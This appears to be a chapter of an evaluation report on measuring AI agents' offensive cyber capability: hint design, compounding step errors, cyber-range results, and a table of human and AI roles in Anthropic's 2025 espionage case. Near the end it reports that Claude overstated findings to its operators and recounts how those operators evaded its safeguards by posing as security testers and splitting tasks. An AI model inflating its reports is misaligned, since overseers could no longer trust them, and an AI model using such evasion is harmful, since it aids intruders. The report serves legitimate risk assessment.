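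Before the runs, the assessor should check whether the hints reveal answers that earn points. In Cybench's login task, the second question asks which file contains the flaw, and the third names the file. GPT-4o got the second question wrong, read the answer in the third and went on to capture the flag. Its subtask score of four out of five records the mistake, but its success in the guided run doesn't show that it could have found the file without the hint. The assessor can check for this problem by giving the full set of hints to somebody who has no access to the machines and asking them the scored questions. Any question they can answer from the hints alone should earn no points at that level.

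A hint can also lower the score by sending the agent down a route that suits it badly. An agent that is good at exploiting software might get into the file server through a software flaw, but if the assessor tells it to use the technician's password, it may spend its whole budget looking for the settings file. Three of the six models in AgentCyberRange did slightly worse with a network map than without one. Only Opus 4.7 dropped by more than two points, and scores varied widely between attempts, so this is weak evidence that the map misled them.

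Hints should therefore give facts about the network and leave the choice of route to the agent. A supplied plan needs more care because it prescribes a route. It should include what to do if a step fails, since an attacker with a good plan would change it if the first password didn't work. The assessor can also write a second plan for a different route and report the better result.

### Whether guided scores predict attacks directed by a skilled human

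The person who writes the hints for a guided run has seen the solution, so the hints can include facts that an experienced criminal using the agent would not have. An expert attacking the wholesaler could tell the agent that settings files often contain passwords, but would not know that this one does or that the file server accepts the same password. Most hints in Cybench and AgentCyberRange give this kind of inside information, so guided scores on them could be well above what a skilled outsider would achieve with the agent.

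They could also be too low, because written hints can't respond to what happens in the run, whereas a person watching the agent can correct a faulty command, notice that the agent has misread a result or stop it from attacking a decoy. Real operators may also contribute something other than hints, such as setting the targets and, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), reviewing the stolen data.

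Adding a person doesn't always help much either. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused challenges from an earlier study at the research organisation RAND. People with AI assistance had generally struggled in that study, showing no statistically significant uplift and almost never solving the harder challenges. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 later solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. Results for people with AI can therefore differ greatly from results for an agent working by itself, and an assessor shouldn't infer one from the other. The comparison doesn't show that the people held the AI back, because the models had improved between the two studies.

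The assessor can measure the combination directly by recruiting experienced testers who have never seen the range, letting them direct the agent, and recording each time they step in. The experiment also needs runs by the agent alone and by similar testers without the agent. Suppose the agent alone succeeds in 10% of runs, the testers alone in 55%, and the two together in 60%. A guided score of 60% would then predict the joint result correctly, but the agent would raise a skilled attacker's success rate by only five percentage points.

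## Calculating how errors compound across steps

An agent carrying out an intrusion has to complete many steps in a row and can fail at each one. An assessor who has a success rate for each step can estimate the chance of completing the whole attack by multiplying the rates, but this relies on assumptions that often don't hold in real attacks.

### The basic formula

Suppose an attack succeeds only if all n of its steps succeed. The agent gets one attempt at each step and has probability p of succeeding at each, regardless of earlier outcomes. Its probability of completing the attack is then pⁿ, which is the AND rule for attack trees with the same probability at every step.

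AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so it makes a convenient example:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97.9% | 50% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

An agent that completes each step correctly 95% of the time would fail about four attacks in five. To succeed in half of its attacks, it would need a per-step success rate of about 97.9%.

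*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete with probability s. The answer is about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps, where p is the agent's success rate on each step. For a 50% chance of completing the task, that is 34 steps when p is 98% and 69 steps when p is 99%. A gain of one percentage point would look trivial on a test of single steps, but here it doubles the length of attack the agent can carry out.

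The success rate has to come from tests on steps of the same size as those in the calculation. If an assessor split each of the 32 steps in two but still used 95%, the predicted chance of completion would fall from 19% to 4%, even though the attack and the agent had not changed.

### Retries

The formula allows one attempt per step, but an agent whose command fails can usually try again. Suppose it can retry each step once without penalty, and the retry is independent of the first attempt. It then fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 19% to 92%.

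The table shows how much this depends on the kind of retry. In every case, the agent's first attempt at any step has a 95% chance of success.

| Retries | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| One restart of the whole attack | 35% |
| One spare attempt in total, for use at any step | 50% |
| Two spare attempts in total | 76% |
| Three spare attempts in total | 90% |
| One retry at every step | 92% |
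| One retry at every step, but half of first failures end the intrusion | 43% |
| One retry at every step, but it works only 40% of the time | 38% |

Allowing three retries across the whole attack is nearly as good as allowing one at each of the 32 steps, because an agent with a 5% failure rate per step needs only 1.6 retries on average. Restarting the whole attack helps much less, since the agent has to get every step right again. An agent that can notice a mistake and fix it mid-attack is therefore far more dangerous than one that has the same success rate per step but must start over. Recovery also depends on the target still working. If a failed exploit crashes the wholesaler's portal server, the agent may have to wait for a technician to restart it before trying again.

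The last two rows show what happens when a failure can end the intrusion or a retry tends to repeat the same mistake. In the first, half of all first failures alert a defender who throws the attacker out, which removes most of the benefit of retrying. In the second, a failed attempt is a sign that the agent lacks some knowledge, so it will probably fail again.

Complete attempts at tasks provide some evidence for this second problem. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has published data in which agents attempt the same software tasks several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of these sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore less likely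 to succeed on the second attempt than its average score suggests. However, each of these runs started afresh, and an agent that can read the error message from its last command may do better.

Retries also use up tokens. AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget per attempt grows, cost per success falls at first because more attempts succeed. It eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or is following a useless lead. A criminal would do better to abandon such a run and start another. The sums are small. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run on a cyber range at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, an agent that completed three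 attacks in ten would cost its operator about $280 per completed attack.

### Unequal and correlated steps

Steps differ in difficulty. If they are independent, averaging their success rates before applying the formula overestimates the chance of completing the attack, unless all the rates are equal. For example, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps and 30% of the time at the last one has an average success rate of 96.8%, which would give a 36% chance of completing the attack. The correct figure is 0.99³¹ × 0.30, or 22%.

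Using each step's own rate removes that error but leaves another, which arises when the agent tends to succeed or fail at several steps together. Suppose an assessor tests two steps on two networks, and the agent averages 50% on each step. Multiplying gives 25%. The true figure, averaged over the two networks, could be quite different:

| How the rates vary | Network A: step 1, step 2 | Network B: step 1, step 2 | Chance of completing both steps |
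|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 25% |
| The same network is easy at both steps | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 41% |
| Each network is easy at one step | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 9% |

The second row is more likely, because a company that neglects its updates probably neglects its passwords too. When an agent's failures are concentrated on well-run networks, it completes more attacks on badly run ones. The effect is large over a long attack. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps on half of all networks and 91% on the other half averages 95%, but it would complete 39% of 32-step attacks, compared with 19% if its success rate were 95% on every network. A criminal who can choose victims would do better by attacking only the first half of networks.

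The third row could describe companies that spend their money either on keeping attackers out or on limiting what intruders can do once inside. An assessor with only the two averages could not tell which row applied.

A weakness in the agent, such as a tendency to write faulty scripts, can also make the outcomes of different steps correlated. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact overall rate only if each rate is measured on runs that completed the earlier steps.

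The formula also leaves out alternative routes, so a failed login counts as the end of the attack even if the agent could get into the file server another way.

### A test on "The Last Ones"

AISI's range is a good test of the formula because AISI reports both how many runs finished and how far the average run got. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts without credentials and must reach a protected database. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten.

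A 30% completion rate over 32 steps corresponds to a constant success rate, p, of 96.3% per step. At that rate, the average number of steps completed before the first failure would be p + p² + … + p³², or about 18. The model averaged about 22. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 each, compared with the 12 expected at a constant rate. The failed runs seem to have got well into the network before they stopped, which suggests that one or more of the later steps were harder.

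Ten runs are too few to rule out a constant success rate per step. An agent with a constant 97.6% chance of success at each step would complete 22 steps on average and have a 46% chance of completing a run. It would complete three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. Taken alone, three completions in ten runs are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Results for two other models point in the same direction, however. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese model it tested jointly with AISI, reached step 17 on average. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed one in ten attempts. The third column below shows what a constant success rate would predict from each average.

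| Model | Average steps | Predicted completions in 10 runs | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |

All three completed fewer runs than their averages imply. Bad luck could explain any one of these shortfalls, but it is a less convincing explanation for all three. An obstacle late in the attack would explain them better. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, is a possible example, since it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that one can't tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long operation.

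The comparison is also imperfect because TechInformed describes the steps as checkpoints on a path that is only "largely" sequential. If an agent can pass some checkpoints out of order, the number it passes isn't quite the number it completed before its first failure.

The AI Security Institute reported that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. By the formula, its success rate per step had risen from 96.3% to 98.4%, which is enough to double the completion rate. Two equally good versions would show a gap that large by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed to complete, so the improvement was probably real. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts in the May results and 2 of 10 in an earlier report, a difference too small to be meaningful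 with so few runs. In July, the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

All these figures depend on the token budget, which the formula does not include. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. None of the models in its study of computing budgets completed the range with fewer than 30 million, so a limit of 10 million would have produced no completions.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest attacks first, because on AISI's and METR's tasks the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Completion rates therefore appear to fall faster with task length than they would from errors alone.

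### Whether errors lead to more errors

The formula also assumes that an agent is as reliable at step 30 as at step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no plan or outside knowledge, so only its length could make it difficult. They gave the models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

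Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for more turns than smaller ones. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so compounding the first-turn success rate across all the turns would have greatly overestimated the chance of staying correct.

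To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history hurt performance even without mistakes in it. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, had hardly any trouble with a perfect history. But all of these models got worse as the share of mistakes rose. A model that sees its own errors becomes more likely to make others, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

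An agent attacking the wholesaler builds up this kind of history, full of failed logins and mistyped commands. If its mistakes made later ones more likely, some runs would fail after a bad start while others went smoothly. This is another way that success on different steps could become correlated.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting old history helped models that don't reason first, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Since today's leading agents reason before acting, self-conditioning may matter less for them than the original result suggests.

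Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. When the researchers gave the models many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors had been independent, this accuracy would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

No model is that reliable at breaking into computers. Sinha and colleagues consider success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks offer many possible actions and more than one correct plan. Their scoring also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, whereas an intruder who types a wrong password can often try another.

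### The half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) avoids the problem of choosing a step size by measuring a task's length as the time a person would need to complete it. Its data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Doubling a task's length then squares the agent's success rate, which is 2^(−t/h) for a task of length t. Here h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

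This is the compounding formula with very small steps. Ord thought it fitted the data because long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task, and because agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take an expert 20 hours, so a 30% completion rate implies a half-life of about 11.5 hours. The agent would complete a 10-hour attack 55% of the time and a 40-hour attack 9% of the time. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. Ten runs on one network are limited evidence for these estimates, which also depend on the failure rate being constant.

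Even the original data gave some reason to doubt a constant failure rate. A constant rate implies that the task length an agent can manage with 80% reliability is about a third of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% length was 15 minutes and the half-life was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues found that across models the 80% length was between a sixth and a quarter of the half-life, which means agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts.

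In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He accepted a later analysis that fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The fitted rate fell for every model. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a half-life predicts. Ord also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

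Zhao argues that curves of this kind can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Across the mixture, it succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict 4% success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds at 25%, nearly all of them the easier kind. The failure rate appears to drop with task length even though it is constant within every task.

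Repeated runs can separate the two explanations, under certain assumptions. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. In the example, both figures are 56%. If the rate really fell as a task went on, two successes in a row on the one-hour task would be rarer than one success on the two-hour task.

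When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main estimates gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, the estimates suggested a rising rate. In the newer set, this result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for tasks that people had actually been timed on. Zhao also notes that an apparent rise may only mean that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. How failure changes over a long task is therefore still unsettled, and an assessor has little basis for extending a success rate from one-hour tasks to a 20-hour intrusion.

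Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't allow. A cyber range with checkpoints comes close, since every run that reaches step 32 has also passed steps 8 and 16. If assessors published how many runs reached each step and how many got past it, readers could see where runs failed instead of inferring it from an average.

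## Checking step scores against end-to-end runs

A range with checkpoints shows where complete attacks stop, but not whether the agent would have managed the same steps if they were tested separately. An assessor needs both kinds of result for the same agent to find out how well step scores predict end-to-end success. Irregular has published both for two OpenAI models.

### Atomic tasks and scenarios

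Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on atomic tasks in three areas and on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attacks. These are the average success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Sol did well in two of the three atomic areas but failed nearly three quarters of the time on the scenarios. Astra's atomic scores were only 6, 15 and 1 percentage points higher, yet its scenario score was more than double Sol's. Someone who saw only the atomic scores would probably have expected a modest improvement.

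According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company's staff write the scenarios by studying real incidents, drawing attack trees from the attackers' decisions and the obstacles they faced, and building new networks on which an agent can attempt similar attacks. The networks contain monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Some scenarios also include recordings of meetings in which somebody mentions a password, or simulated employees, some of whom are more suspicious of deceptive messages than others. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

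Irregular's design has three nested levels. A task tests one skill, a path follows one branch of an attack tree, and a campaign is a full attack with several possible routes. Irregular records why runs fail, for example because the agent chose the wrong branch, lost track of the situation or kept pursuing a dead end. It admits that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

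The atomic tasks in the table come from a separate suite rather than from the scenarios' own steps, which limits what the comparison can show. Multiplying the three atomic scores gives 41% for Sol and 52% for Astra. The scenario scores were 27% and 59%, so the estimate is too high for Sol and too low for Astra. There was no reason to expect a match, because a scenario may need a dozen network attacks and no evasion.

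Several explanations fit Astra's improvement. It may be more reliable at each step, which matters in long attacks because, by the compounding formula, an agent that succeeds at 94% of steps would complete only 29% of 20-step attacks. It may also be better at planning and recovering from mistakes, which short tasks hardly test. Or the scenarios may contain harder steps than the atomic suite, in which case the suite would miss much of the progress. Better evasion is a less likely explanation because the evasion score barely changed.

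Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic tasks at least once. Because it scored 100% in the other two areas, both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. It completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. If every scenario counts equally, it averaged about 66% on those nine. Most of its failures therefore came in scenarios that it completed in other runs, which looks more like inconsistency than a missing skill.

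### Strong parts that don't add up

The gap between step scores and end-to-end performance was wider in late 2025. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that average scores on its hard atomic tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. In realistic networks, the same generation of models often wrote correct commands and suggested sensible next steps, but could not keep to a strategy, remember the network's layout or change course when a route was blocked. Irregular gives no scores for these weaknesses, and its averages combine different models running with different software. The hard tasks were also not very atomic, since they could require an agent to chain several vulnerabilities.

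An agent that succeeds at each step separately can still fail the full run for reasons unrelated to the agent. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built three-layer networks out of vulnerabilities that an AI agent had already exploited one at a time. In such a network, an exploit that only lets the attacker read files can't support a next step that requires running commands. A firewall may also block a connection that an exploit needs when the attacker launches it from a captured machine.

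When Jiang and colleagues chained vulnerabilities at random, their agent completed only 4% of the chains, even though it had notes on how to exploit each vulnerability. The completion rate rose to 43.5% when software first checked that each step provided what the next one needed, and to 60% when the software also checked each exploit's known technical requirements, such as a connection back to the attacker, against the network's rules. Perfect scores on individual exploits therefore don't establish that an attacker could use them one after another on a particular network.

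A score for a single phase may also depend on the layout of the network. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested five agents on 65 tasks that required persistence on several machines. Among agents with similar overall success rates, one did better when it could install its access through a central management system, while GLM-5.2 did better when it had to work through a chain of machines. To predict a complete run from a persistence score, an assessor would need to know which kind of network the score came from.

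### Zero Energy

Most ranges, including "The Last Ones", have a planted path. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a range without one. This range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

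*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three forests, which are groups of Windows machines and accounts with their own administrators. One forest is for the company's ordinary business, one for managing the network and one for research. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, protection for traffic inside the network and security software on the machines. Each agent started on a virtual machine that could reach the network but had no credentials for it. The agent was told only to recover the password hash of the research forest's main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often use it in place of the password itself.

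| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest success, which headlines widely quoted, took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but the contrast is still large with Sol, which scored 94% on Irregular's network tasks and 85% on its exploitation tasks. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

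Both Astra models did original research during their attacks. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. The institute had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, and a suite of atomic tasks built around known techniques could easily have missed it.

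The result has important limits:

- The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so it measures what they can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI responded to alerts. In a median run, a defender would have had 15 hours or more to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and throw it out. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to cyber tests, because models may soon solve nearly all the passive ones.
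- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. This may have made some credentials easier to steal.
- The machines lacked security fixes released from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. An attacker had less to search through, but also fewer ways in.

A misconfigured router in the range also helped the agents. It let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into any outward-facing machine. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could get into such a network from the internet. It is much stronger evidence that an attacker who can already reach the internal services, but has no password, could use them to take control. The next version of the range will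 test these two starting points separately.

Some of the limits may instead make the models look worse than they are. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent might improve on it.

### Scoring a run that nobody planned

When designers plant a path in a range, they can turn it into a list of checkpoints. Suppose an assessor had written a list for Zero Energy anyway, with four items: take over a machine that faces the outside, obtain an employee's account, gain control of the management forest, and gain control of the research forest. An agent that used the router mistake could achieve the objective without completing the first item. It would score three out of four for a completely successful attack, and a reader might conclude that it was weak at getting in. A technique the agent invented during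 the run would also earn no points.

Checking for the administrator's password hash avoids both problems, but it gives no information about how far Sol's failed runs got.

A reasonable compromise is to score what the agent controls at each point instead of the actions it took. The assessor could record when the agent first controls any account in each forest and when it first has administrator rights there. This still assumes that the forests matter to the attack, so experts also have to read some of the logs and identify the obstacles the agent overcame. They can't read everything, since a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens.

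### Succeeding without the weak part

GPT-6 Astra solved only about half of Irregular's evasion tasks on average, but it succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy. The two results are compatible because nobody on that network was responding to alerts. The low evasion score is little reassurance for a company like the wholesaler, which probably has no security team. It is more reassuring for a company that monitors its network closely, provided the evasion tasks resemble its own defences.

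An attacker can also skip a step that someone else has already completed. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same system. An agent that is poor at breaking in could therefore still succeed against a company that had not fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can either develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A low score on exploit development alone would therefore not rule out the Critical level, and neither would a failure to complete a cyber range.

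### Testing the same steps alone and in sequence

Irregular's comparison does not show whether Sol's scenarios failed because the individual steps were hard or because combining them was hard. To separate these causes, an assessor has to test the same agent in the same network on the same steps, separately and as part of a complete attack.

The table below gives invented results for three steps of the attack on the wholesaler. In the first column of results, the agent gets a clean copy of the network and the goal of one step. In the next, it still gets the goal but takes over from a saved point in a real run, with any damage the earlier steps caused. The last column comes from complete runs, in which the agent has to decide for itself what to do, and each figure counts only the runs that reached that step.

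| Step | Alone, clean network | Alone, from a saved run | In a complete run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the portal | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Get into the file server | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Copy the payroll | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| All three (product) | 77% | 69% | 46% |

The step scores predict success in 77% of attacks, but the agent completes only 46%. About 8 percentage points of the difference come from the state in which earlier steps left the network. The other 23 points come from having to choose the next goal and keep track of a long run, and most of that loss occurs at the file server. If the last column had matched the first, the separate tests would have predicted the results of this attack well. With about 35 complete runs and 35 attempts at each separate step, an assessor would detect a gap between 77% and 46% roughly four times out of five.

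No one appears to have published this experiment in full. Jiang and colleagues came closest by testing four models on 1,148 networks. In each network, the agent had to take over three machines in turn and was told which services to attack and which vulnerabilities they had. The last column of the table shows how often the models would have taken all three machines if the second and third had been as hard as the first and the outcomes had been independent.

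| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Predicted from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise a "sustained-compromise gap", meaning that between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that took the first machine failed later, depending on the model. But those runs still had two machines to take. Kimi K3 took each of these in 87% of the runs that reached it, a higher rate than on the first machine. All four models completed more chains than they would have if they had taken every machine at the rate they took the first.

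This doesn't show that attacks get easier as they go on. The runs that got past the first machine may have been on easier networks, or the later vulnerabilities may have been easier to exploit. Scores for the same models on each vulnerability alone would help settle this, but the study doesn't report them. Its 239 vulnerabilities are already packaged separately, so somebody could collect these scores with fewer runs than the main experiment needed.

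Building the networks provided another partial comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro first exploited each vulnerability separately and wrote down how. It then used these notes to attack a sample of 190 chains that had passed basic checks, and completed 89 at the first attempt. Jiang and colleagues attribute 77 of the failures to the way the agent carried out the attack and 24 to steps that didn't fit together. Excluding those 24, the agent completed 54% of the chains. Its one earlier success at each step doesn't show how reliably it could repeat that step. If each set of notes worked 81% of the time, three in a row would work about 53% of the time, even if chaining the steps added no difficulty.

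The study gives clearer evidence about the difficulty of finding the steps. Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the chains when it received only the entry address and the objective. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and the names of the services and vulnerabilities, along with any passwords it needed, raised it to 55.7%. Some of that last increase may reflect the model's prior knowledge of famous vulnerabilities, but it is still larger than the drop from the first machine to the third. Atomic tasks that name the target do not test whether a model can find the steps.

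CyScenarioBench would also suit the full experiment because its tasks, paths and campaigns come from the same attack trees. So far, Irregular's comparison of Sol and Astra gives only overall scores for the scenarios, not for the tasks inside them.

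## Recording which phases humans and AI carried out in real intrusions

In most of the tests described so far, the agent works alone once a run starts. In real intrusions, people and AI usually share the work, and published accounts often describe the division with one figure, such as "90% autonomous". An assessor has to find out what that figure measures before comparing a real case with test results.

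Suppose a criminal spends 40 hours writing software that runs an AI agent and connects it to hacking tools. He names the wholesaler as the target, and the agent issues 2,000 commands over the next five hours. It pauses three times so that he can approve the exploit, approve the use of the technician's password and choose which files to take. He spends a total of 15 minutes picking the target and answering these requests.

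| Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Commands issued during the attack | 100% |
| Working time during the attack | 95% |
| Working time including preparation | 11% |
| Choice of target and approvals | 0% |

A count of phases can understate the AI's share of the work. If the attack has six phases and the criminal took part in four, the AI did only two alone, but it may have done most of the work in all six. A count of decisions depends on how small a choice counts as a decision, since the agent also chose which command to run next about 2,000 times.

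Each measure serves a different purpose, so a single percentage can't replace them all. At 15 minutes per victim, for example, the criminal could supervise about 30 such attacks in an eight-hour day, which matters more to potential victims than who typed the commands.

### Anthropic's 2025 espionage case

A table with one row per phase is more informative. Each row records who chose the goal, planned the steps, executed them, checked the results and approved continuing. The table should also have a row for preparation and mark answers as unclear where the evidence is inconclusive.

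Anthropic's November 2025 account of an espionage campaign is detailed enough to fill in most of the table. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate.

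The entries below also draw on an interview with Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

| Phase | Chose the goal | Planned the steps | Executed them | Checked the results | Approved continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the attack software | Humans | Humans | Humans | Unclear | Humans |
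| Choosing targets | Humans | Unclear | Humans | Unclear | Humans |
| Reconnaissance | Humans | AI | AI | Humans | Humans |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Humans | AI | AI | AI, then humans | Humans |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Humans, but AI chose which systems to try | AI | AI | AI, then humans | Humans |
| Collecting and copying data | Humans, but AI judged which data were valuable | AI | AI | Humans | Humans |
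| Documenting the attack | Unclear | AI | AI | Unclear | None reported |

Once the attack was under way, AI did nearly all the execution, while people approved each important transition. Anthropic's best-known estimate, that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", mainly describes execution. Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which isn't the same as tactical work, even though the two figures add up to 100%. Klein called building the software the hardest part of the operation, so including it would presumably raise the human share. He also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. This is a more direct estimate of uplift, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the number.

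The AI's share could be even higher when measured by time. In Anthropic's example of an exploit, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The AI's share of the working time was therefore between 86% and 99%.

The planning column is the least certain. Anthropic says Claude broke the attack into smaller tasks, but it also says the human-built software tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. If the operators wrote the order of the phases into that software, they did part of the planning in advance, much as an assessor does in a guided run.

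The last approval is also hard to interpret. In the database example, Claude downloads the results before the operator approves the final list of data to take, so it isn't clear how much of the theft the operator could still have prevented.

### Checks, approvals and brief decisions

Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that people had to come back to check the credentials and findings, which slowed the campaign.

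A check of this kind is evidence that the AI had a weakness, but an approval may not be, because the operators might have required it only to limit their own risk. A more reckless group could drop the approvals immediately, but if it dropped the checks, it would waste time on false leads unless it found a more reliable model. The table should therefore record checks and approvals separately, even where one person did both in the same two minutes.

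Those two minutes may also have mattered more than the hours of automated work before them. If Claude had reported ten passwords and only one worked, an operator who picked the right one could have prevented nine failed logins and a possible alarm. To judge how important a human decision was, an assessor has to work out what the AI would have done without it. Anthropic's account doesn't include enough detail to do that.

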